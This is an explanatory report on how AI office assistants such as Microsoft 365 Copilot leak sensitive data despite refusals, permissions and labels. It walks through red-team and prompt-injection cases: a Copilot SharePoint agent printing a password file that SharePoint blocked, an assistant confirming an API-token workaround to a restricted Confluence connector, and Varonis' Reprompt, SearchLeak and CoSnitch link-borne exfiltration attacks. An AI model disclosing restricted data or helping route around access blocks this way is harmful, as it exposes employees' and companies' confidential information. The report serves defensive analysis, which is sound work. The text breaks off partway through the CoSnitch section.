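# Why AI assistants disclose sensitive data after first refusing, and why the copies are hard to control

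## What an AI assistant can read, and what a refusal does

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a product that answers people's requests using a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Many assistants now also read files, email and web pages for their users, so they handle material that only some people are allowed to see, such as payroll records or passwords. Companies try to stop assistants from giving that material to the wrong person. These blocks sometimes fail outright, and quite often they stop one request but not a later one, because the person rewords the request or reaches the same file through another part of the product. Once the assistant has written the text out, nobody can reliably retrieve every copy.

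Suppose an employee asks her company's office assistant what her manager earns. The figure is in a spreadsheet that the payroll department keeps on a shared drive. Whether she gets it depends on where the figure is when she asks and what could prevent the assistant from including it in its answer.

### Where the salary can sit

A language model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training so that the model predicts text better. Weights can hold traces of particular passages, including personal details. If the company had trained a model on its payroll records, the weights could contain the manager's salary, and no administrator could restrict it to certain users, because every user of the model gets the same weights. Erasing someone's data may require retraining or deleting the model, according to draft guidance from the UK's data protection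 regulator quoted in *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026). Copilot mostly avoids this problem because Microsoft does not train the underlying models on users' prompts, Copilot's responses or the company data that Copilot fetches.

The salary is far more likely to reach the model through the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes an answer. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot sends the model the user's request together with the provider's own instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the product has remembered about the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, treats this input as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. When the assistant uses a tool, such as a file search, the software adds the result as another message and runs the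 model again.

Before Copilot's model writes anything, the product searches the company's files and mail for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. A connector, which lets an assistant fetch content from another service on a signed-in user's behalf, does the same for an outside file store. So even if an employee types only one line, the model may have a whole salary sheet in its context. The context may also include text written by outsiders, which allows prompt injection, where the assistant follows instructions hidden in that text as if its user had given them.

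Many assistants also carry information from one chat to the next. Jazlan and colleagues distinguish saved memories, which the user asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the provider's software infers from past chats. If a payroll clerk once pasted part of the salary sheet into a chat to get help with a formula, the figures may now be in the clerk's chat history, in a memory derived from it, or both. According to Microsoft, Copilot keeps its memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox.

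Users can't easily see everything in this store. Jarin and colleagues opened accounts for invented people, worked up to 83 kinds of personal detail into ordinary conversation, and then questioned five commercial assistants about them in June and July 2026. On average, pointed questions brought out about 21 percentage points more of the details than the assistants' memory pages showed. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. Replika, a companion chatbot, disclosed no health details in reply to direct questions but disclosed all of them when the researchers set it tasks instead. Gemini, which the researchers let send email, put 59 of the 83 details into messages to a third party at least once. The audit used only two invented people, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a detail one kind of question fails to bring out may be disclosed in response to another. *Vulnerabilities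 in Personalization* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was showing ChatGPT users a summary by default instead of the individual entries.

Removing the salary takes several steps. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Disconnecting an app stops future access, but the app's data stays in any conversation that already used it. Microsoft tells Copilot users to delete the saved memory and separately deal with whatever the product inferred from chat history. In one setup, after Jarin and colleagues deleted everything the products let them delete, ChatGPT still disclosed details in response to 26.7% of their direct questions, compared with 0.6% for Claude.

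### Where a block can act

Access control consists of rules, in the system that stores the data, that set what each account can open. Microsoft says Copilot surfaces only company data that the user already has permission to view, so if the payroll department has locked its folder, the search won't return the spreadsheet and the model will have no figure from it to disclose. The rules apply to the account regardless of how a request is worded, and they typically take no account of earlier attempts, so repeating the request, rewording it or starting a new session gives the same result. The weakness is that permissions can be too broad. If somebody in payroll once shared the folder with the whole company, the employee has permission even if nobody meant her to have it, and an assistant that searches everything she can open may find a file she would never have come across herself.

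Encryption allows a finer rule. An administrator can set a sensitivity label, a tag that states how confidential a file or email is, to encrypt the file and limit what readers can do with it. Microsoft separates the right to read a file (VIEW) from the right to copy text out of it (EXTRACT). If the employee has only VIEW, Copilot gives her a link to the salary sheet but no summary. The documentation also lists gaps. If somebody encrypted the file separately from its label, Copilot's chat can return the text to a user who lacks EXTRACT. Channel Agent, an assistant for group channels in Microsoft's Teams chat application, checks only the rights of the person who asks, so it can summarize the sheet in front of colleagues who could not open it.

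A safeguard is a check outside the model, such as a filter or classifier, that can block or alter what goes in or comes out. One kind is a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, an administrator's rule that keeps software from processing or sending labeled content. Under such a policy, Copilot will link to a labeled salary sheet but won't summarize it, even for someone authorized to access the file. Other safeguards scan text for patterns that suggest sensitive data, and some newer designs track where each piece of information came from and use that to decide what to block.

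A safeguard that checks each message alone has no record of earlier attempts. One that keeps a history can catch the fifth request for the same salary if it can tell that all five came from one person. Without such a link or some other independent signal, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a safeguard cannot both avoid interfering with ordinary users and withstand repeated attempts.

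A refusal is an answer in which the model itself declines a request. It does not remove data from the context, so a spreadsheet that was there before the refusal is still there afterward. The model has a record of earlier attempts only as far as the context contains them. OpenAI ranks the text in a conversation by authority, with its own rules at the top and the instructions of developers and users below them. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority, so an earlier refusal does not bind the model, which has to reach the same result again from the rules. OpenAI adds that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document setting out this ranking prescribes.

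### Why the next attempt stays open

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, and higher values give less likely ones a better chance. Two identical requests can therefore get different answers. If the model is likely but not certain to refuse the employee, some runs will produce the salary, and the more times she asks, the more likely she is to get it.

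*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary when the same request is repeated. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model graded each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one grade. With the temperature fixed, the average was 7.8% at zero and 19.4% at 1.0. Replies should not vary at temperature zero, so the variation there probably comes from rounding in the graphics chips and inconsistent grading. Partial answers account for a good part of the overall variation, and counting them as refusals lowers the overall average from 24.9% to 11.4%.

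Instability in Larsen's tests was concentrated where the rules are unclear. Larsen classed 89% of the requests for copyrighted text as unstable, and none of the self-harm requests. That pattern may also apply to an office assistant asked about a salary, although none of the figures above carries over directly, since Larsen tested harmful requests on models that are small by current standards. Whether this employee may know that salary seems to be one of the unclear questions, because the answer depends on who she is and why she wants it, and the human resources department may answer the same question for somebody else every day.

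Wording changes the odds of a refusal because the probabilities depend on all the text in the context. In Larsen's data, verdicts were more consistent for requests with obviously alarming words and less consistent for requests several sentences long, though both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21). Asking for the manager's salary as part of a budgeting task gives the software a different input from asking for the salary alone, so refusing one request does not mean it will refuse the other.

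An earlier refusal is usually absent from a new session, because the product builds a fresh context from the provider's instructions, the new request and perhaps some memory. ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations, but OpenAI says that it does not retain every detail. It uses the feature to learn a user's interests and preferences, and a refusal reveals little about either. A temporary chat leaves out earlier memories. A refusal can also be lost within one long conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds what the model can process, the software shortens it, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not be able to tell what was removed.

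### What counts as disclosure

Under OpenAI's standard, the assistant must not give away privileged content word for word, in paraphrase, or in any other form from which someone could reconstruct it. This is more useful here than a standard that counts only the number itself as a leak. Summaries are the obvious risk. Suppose the assistant refuses to state the manager's pay but will give averages. The average for a team of five, including the manager, is 60,000, and the average for the four who report to the manager is 52,500. The manager's salary is therefore exactly 5 × 60,000 − 4 × 52,500 = 90,000.

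Hints also count as disclosure, as does confirming that something exists. A reply that declines to open "the October list of planned pay cuts" tells the employee that the list exists. OpenAI wants refusals to neither confirm nor deny confidential content. Its example is a model with a hidden instruction never to use a certain word. If a user asks whether the instructions mention the word, "yes" leaks the instruction and "no" is a lie, so the model should decline to answer. Copilot's link to a view-only file also confirms that the file exists, but this seems harmless because the user is allowed to open it. A model can also disclose data without stating it in a readable sentence. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models which refused every direct request for a secret number could still give away enough in their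 answers to unrelated, harmless requests for the researchers to work out short numbers.

However the salary gets out, it appears as ordinary text, without the spreadsheet's label or encryption. Those protections work because the programs that open the spreadsheet check them. The employee can paste the text into a private email or photograph it, and the payroll department's settings don't control what the next reader does with it.

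Microsoft restores some of the protection inside its own products. In Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, a document that Copilot drafts from labeled material can inherit the label. If the software cannot apply the label, it does not add the text. But Copilot does not recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so text from those meetings and chats loses its label. Administrators also cannot stop users from copying Channel Agent's answers.

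Some copies arise without anyone deciding to make them. Jazlan and colleagues recorded the network traffic of 20 popular chatbot websites during a single test conversation and found 17 of them sharing information with at least one outside company. Three sent readable pieces of both the question and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did. These were consumer chatbots. With an office assistant under a business contract, the harder problem for the company is finding out what the assistant wrote. Copilot's audit log records that a search took place, but Microsoft directs administrators to a separate tool for the prompt and response. Neither the log nor that tool covers Copilot in Teams if the company has turned transcripts off there.

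## A SharePoint file that was blocked on screen and printed by Copilot

Many of the company files that Copilot searches sit in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites and shared documents. In *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, Barradell-Johns (2025) described a test by his employer, Pen Test Partners, a British company that clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. While using an account at one client, his team found a text file named something like "Passwords.txt" next to an encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information. SharePoint blocked the download and every way of opening the text file in the browser. The testers then asked a Copilot agent for the contents. The agent printed them, and the passwords unlocked the spreadsheet.

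A SharePoint agent is a version of Copilot that answers questions about a SharePoint site. Once a company licenses Microsoft 365 Copilot, every site has one by default, and Barradell-Johns says companies often don't realize this. People who can edit a site can also add custom agents that draw on several sites, though a site owner may have to approve them.

Going through the agent also let the testers copy the chat text freely, although the file's permission was meant to prevent copying. It also kept them off the "accessed by" list that SharePoint shows for a file. Barradell-Johns checked this in a test environment, where a file he opened directly showed a view and a file he read through an agent showed none. Microsoft gives administrators tools that record who uses agents and which files the agents read, but in his experience even mature organizations monitor little besides billing.

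The agent sometimes refused requests that looked malicious. Barradell-Johns reports, without giving figures, that requests worked best when the testers presented them as an effort to protect the organization. A chat message doesn't prove that its sender works in security. But real security staff make similar requests when they clean up stray passwords, so refusing all of them would get in their way. Barradell-Johns does not say whether the agent refused to print the password file before it complied, but SharePoint's own block clearly failed in that case.

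### Permission to read and no way to open

The account's permission on the file was Restricted View, which lets a user list documents and read them in the browser but not download, print or copy them. A company might use it to let a contractor read a price list without keeping a copy.

A user with permission to read a file can view it in the browser only if SharePoint has a program that can display that type of file. Microsoft's *Understanding permission levels* explains this for a similar permission, View Only. If the server has such a program, the user can view the document in the browser but can't download it. If it doesn't, the user can download the file. Restricted View doesn't allow downloads, so if a file has no working viewer, the user can't open it despite having permission to read it.

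Plain text files seem to fall into this gap. *Bypass SharePoint Restricted View to exfiltrate data using Copilot AI and more…* (Barradell-Johns, 2025), a follow-up published two weeks later, reported that SharePoint's usual text editor could not preview a text file under Restricted View. But a second reading tool in SharePoint did open it, and every browser method had failed at the client, so a missing viewer may not be the whole explanation. Barradell-Johns wrote in his first post that the team was still investigating the cause. A January 2026 reprint omits that sentence and doesn't give a cause.

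Another possibility is a site-wide setting that blocks downloads. According to Microsoft's *Block download policy for SharePoint sites and OneDrive*, the setting limits users to browser-only access but exempts programs that run inside the service, such as antivirus scanners and search crawlers. Search crawlers read files to build the index that people and Copilot search. If the crawler can read a file that no user can download, the text may reach Copilot through the index. That would fit what happened at the client, but it is an inference, because Barradell-Johns does not name a mechanism.

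Microsoft documents the same weakness in another SharePoint setting, which stops people from copying text out of the files in a library. Microsoft says the restriction takes effect when somebody downloads a file, so Copilot can still summarize a file while it stays in SharePoint.

Barradell-Johns concludes that administrators can't rely on Restricted View against a motivated attacker. This would be true even without Copilot, since anyone who can read a page can photograph it or write it down. Copilot makes the copying faster, and at the client it also printed a file that the testers had found no other way to view.

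### How far Redmond's reply goes

Tony Redmond, who writes about managing Microsoft's office software, replied on his site, Office 365 for IT Pros, with *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* on May 12, 2025, and *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue* on May 20. He thought the test revealed nothing new and depended on a compromised account, poor file management and a failure to use available protections. He also suggested, with some sarcasm, that Pen Test Partners wanted the publicity. The firm sells security tests, and Redmond's site sells a guide to Office 365.

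He is right that an outsider needs an employee's account to use Copilot, and that companies should protect accounts with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But the weakness doesn't depend on a break-in. Restricted View is for people with legitimate accounts whom the company doesn't want taking copies. A contractor in that position could pass multifactor authentication and ask the agent the same question.

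Redmond also says that Copilot can find only what the signed-in user can access. Barradell-Johns does not dispute this, and says that SharePoint's permission model allowed the account to view the file. But the permission came with the condition that the user could not take the text away, and Copilot applied the permission without the condition. Redmond's point therefore answers the worry that Copilot might show files to people with no rights to them, but it does not answer most of the finding.

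Part of Redmond's reply is about a different file. He assumed that Copilot had printed the encrypted spreadsheet, but Barradell-Johns's file was a plain text file stored beside it. Redmond also assumed that the spreadsheet was encrypted with Excel's ordinary password protection. He showed Copilot displaying passwords from a worksheet protected this way, and explained that Microsoft's search service can index the contents. The demonstration still makes the search index a more plausible explanation for the original case, because in both cases Copilot returned text that a person opening the file would not simply have been shown.

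Redmond is more persuasive about the protections. He recommends sensitivity labels that deny Copilot the right to extract text, the DLP policy for Copilot, and Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that keeps a whole site out of general search and Copilot. These would have stopped Copilot from printing many files, but it is less clear whether they would have stopped it from printing this one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) says the DLP rule covers labeled emails, Office documents and PDFs. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) says the rule will apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them. Neither mentions plain text, so a company that followed the advice could have protected the spreadsheet and left its passwords readable in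 the file next to it.

Restricted Content Discovery works regardless of file type, but it exempts files the user has recently worked with, as Microsoft's test showed a year later. An attacker who took over the account of a regular user of the password file could still find it.

The DLP policy also reveals a little more than Redmond first suggested. In May 2025 he wrote that it hides even a file's metadata, such as its name. In February 2026 the same site tested the policy with a confidential email about an invented project. Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which told the user that the email existed. The policy can also fail outright, as it did when a code error exposed confidential emails. A separate Copilot check against leaks covered only the first request.

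Microsoft turns the agents on by default, but the customer has to label the files, write the policy and restrict the sites. Microsoft acknowledges that protections are worthless until a company implements them. The simplest and most dependable fix for the password file, which Barradell-Johns puts first, is to keep passwords out of SharePoint or give access only to people who need them. The agent cannot print a file that isn't there or that it has no permission to read.

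### VIEW, EXTRACT and the defaults that grant both

Copilot checks the copying limits set by an encrypting label, so a user who has VIEW but not EXTRACT gets no summary, as with the salary sheet. But under Restricted View, Copilot printed text that SharePoint would not let the user copy.

Administrators can easily grant EXTRACT without thinking about Copilot. When they set up an encrypting label, Microsoft preselects the Editor permission level, which includes EXTRACT. Keeping this default shuts out unauthorized readers but lets Copilot quote the file to everyone who is authorized. In Outlook, the Do Not Forward option withholds EXTRACT, while the Encrypt-Only option grants it.

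Whoever encrypts a file always has every right over it, so Copilot can always return the contents to that person. This weakens the protection in the situation Redmond had in mind, where an attacker controls an employee's account, because the attacker could ask Copilot for anything that employee had encrypted.

Some labels only mark a file as "Confidential" without encrypting it. Such a file has no usage rights for Copilot to check, so the company also needs a DLP policy to keep Copilot from summarizing it.

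The EXTRACT check also has a gap in Microsoft's Edge browser. Copilot in Edge can use the content of an encrypted document open in the active tab even when the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the company also applies DLP in the browser. A stricter label setting prevents Office programs from sending a file's content to Microsoft's online services, including Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) reports that Microsoft has widened this block from selected services to all of them. The wider block also disables suggested replies, text predictions and, in the older version of Outlook, a safeguard that checks for possible DLP violations.

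### What happens to the label when someone copies the answer

When Copilot creates a new document from several sources, the document inherits the label with the highest priority among them. The inherited label replaces a lower one, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher one. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) describes a July 2026 release that applies this rule to files Copilot generates and notifies the user if Copilot can't apply the label.

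When a person copies text out of the chat, the original file's sensitivity label doesn't go with it. A label is part of the metadata of a file or email, as Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains, and pasted text doesn't include the original file's metadata.

An administrator reported this problem on a Microsoft forum in February 2025 (Ingo-Hampe, 2025, *How to apply automatically a sensitivity label from clipboard?*). Users had asked Copilot to summarize a confidential document and pasted the summary into an email, but the email kept its "general" label. An automatic labeling policy did not seem to help. This is a single report, and nobody in the thread offered a solution. Microsoft's later advice in *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* is consistent with the report. Microsoft tells administrators to set labeling requirements in Outlook if users need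 to manually label drafts containing Copilot's text.

Withholding the EXTRACT right is safer than relying on label inheritance, because Copilot then doesn't produce the text. Inheritance probably wouldn't have helped in the Pen Test Partners case, since there is no sign that the password file had a label.

### Microsoft's comparison with its competitors

Redmond worried more about employees sending files to ChatGPT than about the Copilot finding, because a company may not know how an outside service manages or keeps those files. Connectors make such transfers routine. After a user signs in and consents, the outside assistant receives a token that lets it request files from SharePoint with that user's permissions.

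A Microsoft white paper compares Copilot with three competitors' assistants, using results as of May 18, 2026, and recommends Microsoft's own connectors. The testers asked each product to summarize a named file, included a link to it, and varied the file's protections. Copilot and Gemini Enterprise chose their models automatically, while ChatGPT Enterprise used GPT 5.5 Thinking and Claude Enterprise used Opus 4.7.

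| Condition of the file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled, with sensitive data and a DLP policy against Copilot processing | Did not process the file | Read the file | Read the file | Read the file |
| Encrypted and open in Excel, with EXTRACT withheld | Did not process the file | Extracted and summarized the text | Could not reach the file through an add-in | Extracted and summarized the text |
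| On a site with Restricted Content Discovery; user has access and used the file recently | Found the file | Found it after several prompts that named the file and site | Found the file | Found the file |
| On a site restricted to certain groups; user is outside them | Reported that the file was not accessible | No access | No access | Found the file and gave a high-level summary from search metadata |

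The DLP result is less surprising than it looks, since the policy blocks processing by Copilot. Purview, Microsoft's system for managing labels and DLP policies, treats outside assistants differently. According to calebamcdowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*, Purview can enforce a policy during a Copilot exchange, but it collects data from ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise only after the fact. Microsoft says the rival assistants do "not honor" the policy, which suggests that they received a rule and ignored it, but the white paper gives no evidence of that. Still, a Copilot policy does not keep a file away from the other assistants a company's employees connect.

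The Excel result is closer to the Pen Test Partners case. Copilot enforced the limit on copying, but two competitors' add-ins (small programs that run inside Excel) did not. Excel has to decrypt a file before the user can read it, and an add-in can presumably then read the open sheet. Encryption protected the file better when it was closed. In the basic test, none of the three outside assistants decrypted the file, even for a user with access, which keeps the text safe but makes those assistants useless for that file. But when the testers added a DLP policy against Copilot, Claude decrypted what Microsoft calls a "content preview." Microsoft does not explain the difference.

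ChatGPT found the file on the hidden site after earlier attempts had failed, but those failures look more like unsuccessful searches than refusals, and the user was allowed to open the file all along. All four products, including Copilot, found it because the setting doesn't hide files that a user has recently worked with. When the user had access but no recent activity on the file, none of the products could find it, and Copilot could use it only if the user had already opened it in an Office program.

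Claude's summary is the only result in the table in which an assistant described a file to someone outside the allowed groups. Microsoft says the summary came from search metadata, and it warns elsewhere in the white paper that file names, paths, titles and snippets can leak this way. The title may be the most sensitive part of a document called "October list of planned pay cuts." Microsoft seems partly responsible. It says that ChatGPT and Gemini may work from stored copies but doesn't say this of Claude, so Microsoft's own search interface probably returned the metadata in response to a request made for a user whom the site excluded.

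Microsoft does not report how many times it ran each test. A model can answer identical requests differently, so the table shows what happened in these tests but can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. Copilot did no better than the other three products when a file contained sensitive data but had no label, because all four read it.

### Synced copies and outdated permissions

Connectors are either federated or synced. A federated connector requests a file from SharePoint when the user asks a question, and Microsoft checks the user's permission at that moment. A synced connector copies files, or their text and metadata, into the outside company's storage ahead of time so that searches run faster. The assistant then answers from the copy, using the SharePoint permissions as of the last sync.

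Suppose the connector last synced at nine, and at noon payroll removes an employee's access to the salary sheet. SharePoint blocks her from then on, but the outside assistant may still disclose the salary to her until the next sync, because the copied permissions still include her. Microsoft calls this the "stale permissions window." Its length depends on how often the connector syncs and whether each sync covers all the content or only part of it. The copy can also miss a changed label or a revoked file. Federated access avoids the delay, but the text still leaves the company's systems whenever the assistant retrieves it.

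Microsoft presents immediate permission updates as an advantage of Copilot. However, Knostic's *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions* reports that Copilot could still reveal sensitive details about a file to a user who had lost access to it, probably because its sync lagged behind the change. Knostic is a security vendor that benefits from such findings, and Microsoft may have shortened the delay since. Still, the report is a reason to doubt that staying inside Microsoft's products removes the problem entirely, because a search index is also a kind of copy.

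Microsoft recommends that other providers check permissions whenever a user asks a question, and promptly delete or re-encrypt stored copies after somebody loses access or a label changes. This would shorten the time during which an outdated permission can expose a file. Microsoft also recommends that providers log which files they accessed and what they stored, so that a customer can find out what was exposed.

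### A Confluence restriction on one connection

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a 2026 incident in which a block on one route left another open. NordLayer, which sells security products to businesses, found it with its own monitoring tool. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation site. The official connection used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking assistants to other software, and appeared to prevent the assistant from reading the pages. The employee asked whether an API token, a password-like code that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf, would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

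Unlike in the SharePoint case, where the assistant got around a restriction on the person, here the employee got around a restriction on the assistant's connection by suggesting a different one. Confluence evidently accepted the token. A token of this kind usually carries the permissions of the person who creates it, so the employee could probably have read the same pages in a browser. If so, the company may have meant to keep the pages only from the assistant, but it had put that rule in the connection and not in Confluence.

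Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer blames a technical limitation, saying that assistants don't retain a company's rules between sessions. That doesn't explain much here, because the employee proposed the other route, and even an assistant that remembered the restriction would still have had to refuse the suggestion. The account comes from one vendor and omits the company's name and the reason for the restriction, so it shows how such a bypass can happen but not how common it is.

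NordLayer recommends that companies give employees an approved way to reach the information, because those who are simply blocked may look for a way around it. A company that wants to keep the pages from assistants also needs to control who can create API tokens and what those tokens can open.

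## Copilot's leak check that ran only on the first request

The Confluence restriction covered one connection and left another open. A block that covers the right connection can still fail if it runs only once. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes such a failure in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that people use it through a personal Microsoft account and that Microsoft builds it into Windows and the Edge browser. Varonis, a data security company, sells a product that monitors what Microsoft 365 Copilot reads and writes, so it benefits when people worry about Copilot.

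In the SharePoint case, the company wanted to restrict the person asking, but in Reprompt an outsider takes data the user is allowed to see. The user clicks a genuine Microsoft link that contains a request the outsider wrote, and Copilot carries out the request as if the user had typed it. Access control doesn't prevent this, because Copilot is using the user's account, which has permission to see the data.

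Copilot can leak data when it fetches web pages while working on an answer, because a page's address can contain extra text that whoever runs the site receives. Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually would not fetch a page without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before sending the request. The researchers got past the first safeguard by giving Copilot a misleading reason. They tested the second safeguard with a made-up secret phrase, which Copilot removed from the first request but sent unchanged in the second.

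Varonis concludes that the safeguard applied only to the initial web request. This is probably right, but the evidence is one published demonstration, and Varonis doesn't say how many times it ran the test. If the safeguard itself relied on a language model, it might catch a phrase once and miss it the next time by chance. The news reports repeat Varonis's explanation without testing it. Microsoft fixed the problem, which supports the finding but doesn't establish how the check worked.

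### Why a check might run once

Varonis guesses, plausibly, that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast. Scanning outgoing text makes the user wait, especially if a second model does the scanning. If each check takes half a second and an answer needs eight pages, fetched one after another, checking every request adds four seconds to the answer, compared with half a second for checking only the first.

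The same behavior could arise in other ordinary ways. Programs often repeat a request automatically when a website is slow to respond, and a programmer might assume that a repeat has already passed the check. Or the check might run only when the user's message enters the program, so if Copilot sent several requests while working on that message, the later ones would skip the check.

The phrase must have survived the first check somewhere, because if Copilot had resent the cleaned request, the second one would have been clean too. Copilot probably built the second request from its context, which still contained the phrase. The check had changed one outgoing copy and left the original in place, much as a spreadsheet stays in the context after a refusal.

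### Checking the request or checking the data

A check that runs on every request as it leaves can stop an exact repeat without remembering anything. It also has to run when a user asks for another version of an answer, because the new answer may involve requests that the earlier check didn't cover. Varonis advises companies to make safeguards persist across repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated outputs.

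Follow-up requests are harder to catch because they can differ from the one the check blocked. Suppose Copilot's memory of a user includes her ten-digit phone number, and the safeguard searches outgoing requests for ten-digit numbers. The table compares that safeguard with one that tracks the data. The second safeguard marks the number as private when it enters the context. It then holds any request to an outside site until the user approves it, because the number may have influenced what the model writes in ways the safeguard can't detect.

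| Outgoing request | Search of the first request only | Search of every request | Check that follows the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole phone number | Number removed | Number removed | Held for approval |
| The same request again | Number sent | Number removed | Held for approval |
| Two more requests with five digits each | Both sent | Both sent | Held for approval |
| A weather page, with nothing private in the address | Sent | Sent | Held for approval |

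Checking every request for sensitive data would have stopped the repeated request that Varonis demonstrated, but it would miss a number split across two requests. Tracking where the data goes would stop both, but it would also interrupt harmless requests such as checking the weather, and users who have to approve every page will probably start approving without reading.

A simpler improvement is to record what data has already left. If five digits of the phone number went to one site, the software can then block the other five. To do this, it has to link the two requests, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* describes the difficulty of doing so. But in Reprompt all the requests came from one signed-in account, so Microsoft could have linked them easily.

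### Why closing the chat did not stop the leak

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and the browser tab displays the conversation. According to Varonis, the user's session stayed valid after the chat closed, so Copilot could continue with the request. The user did not have to do anything after the first click. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* lists the data an attacker could collect this way, including the user's name, location, file access history and past conversations.

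Most of the instructions came after the opening request, so that request didn't show what Copilot sent out. Copilot contacted the outsider's server, which replied with further instructions that could depend on what Copilot had already disclosed. In an example from The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the server detects which industry the victim works in and then requests more sensitive details. Someone who kept the original link could read only the first instruction. Security software on the user's computer couldn't read the later ones either, because that exchange took place between Microsoft's servers and the outsider's.

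Copilot itself sent every request, so Microsoft was able to log each one. SecurityWeek's *New 'Reprompt' Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* therefore goes too far in calling the theft "undetectable." The business version already had some records of this sort. Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft 365 Copilot had auditing, company-wide DLP and administrator restrictions that Copilot Personal lacked.

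### Report, fix and affected products

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft released a fix about four and a half months later, on January 13, 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026) also dates the report to August and the fix to January 13. Varonis published its findings the day after the fix.

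Microsoft told SecurityWeek that it had "rolled out protections that address the scenario described" and was adding measures against similar techniques. Microsoft did not say in the statement whether the leak check now runs on every request.

Malwarebytes found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the research, and iTnews knew of no reports of such use. This is somewhat less reassuring than usual because the theft left so few traces on the victim's computer. Microsoft is best placed to look for past cases.

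Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that businesses buy. Varonis says that enterprise customers were safe, but it also writes that the attack "bypasses enterprise security controls entirely," and the two statements are hard to reconcile. An employee might use the consumer version at work, but the company's controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot would not apply there, so the attack would not bypass them.

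### SearchLeak: a check that ran too late

Five months later, on June 15, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported that a link could also carry a request into the business version's Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The researchers were surprised that this worked, because they expected extra protections in a business product.

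A different safeguard failed. Copilot's answer can contain web code, such as an instruction to load an image, and loading an image sends a request to whatever address the code gives. Microsoft's safeguard turned such code into plain text so that the browser would only display it, but it did this only once the answer was complete. The browser processed the answer piece by piece as Copilot wrote it, so the request had already left by the time the safeguard ran. Another rule limited which sites the page could load images from, but it allowed Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, which passed the request on to the outsider's server.

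SearchLeak needed no repeated request because the check ran too late to stop the leak on the first one, whereas in Reprompt the check skipped the second request. The two flaws are related because Microsoft had tied each check to one stage of Copilot's work, and the data could leave at another. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the browser displays it.

The potential damage was larger than in Reprompt because Copilot could search everything the employee could open. That included one-time login codes in email, which an attacker could use within minutes, and indexed files on matters such as salaries and acquisitions. Narrower permissions could not have stopped the attack, but they would have reduced the data it could steal.

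The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the victim had to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

The January fix was for Copilot Personal, and SearchLeak defeated a different safeguard in a different product. These two cases therefore don't fit very well with The Next Web's argument that each recent Copilot disclosure got past protections the previous fix was supposed to establish. Microsoft does seem to have missed the entry point they share, a link that can start Copilot working on somebody else's instructions.

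### CoSnitch: refusals that explained too much

Varonis' *CoSnitch*, published on August 18, 2026, returns to Copilot Personal. A link was supposed to fill in the message box and leave the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting made the request run as soon as the page loaded. If the user had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, Copilot could search those too. The connectors worked as designed, but they were built on the assumption that requests came from the user.

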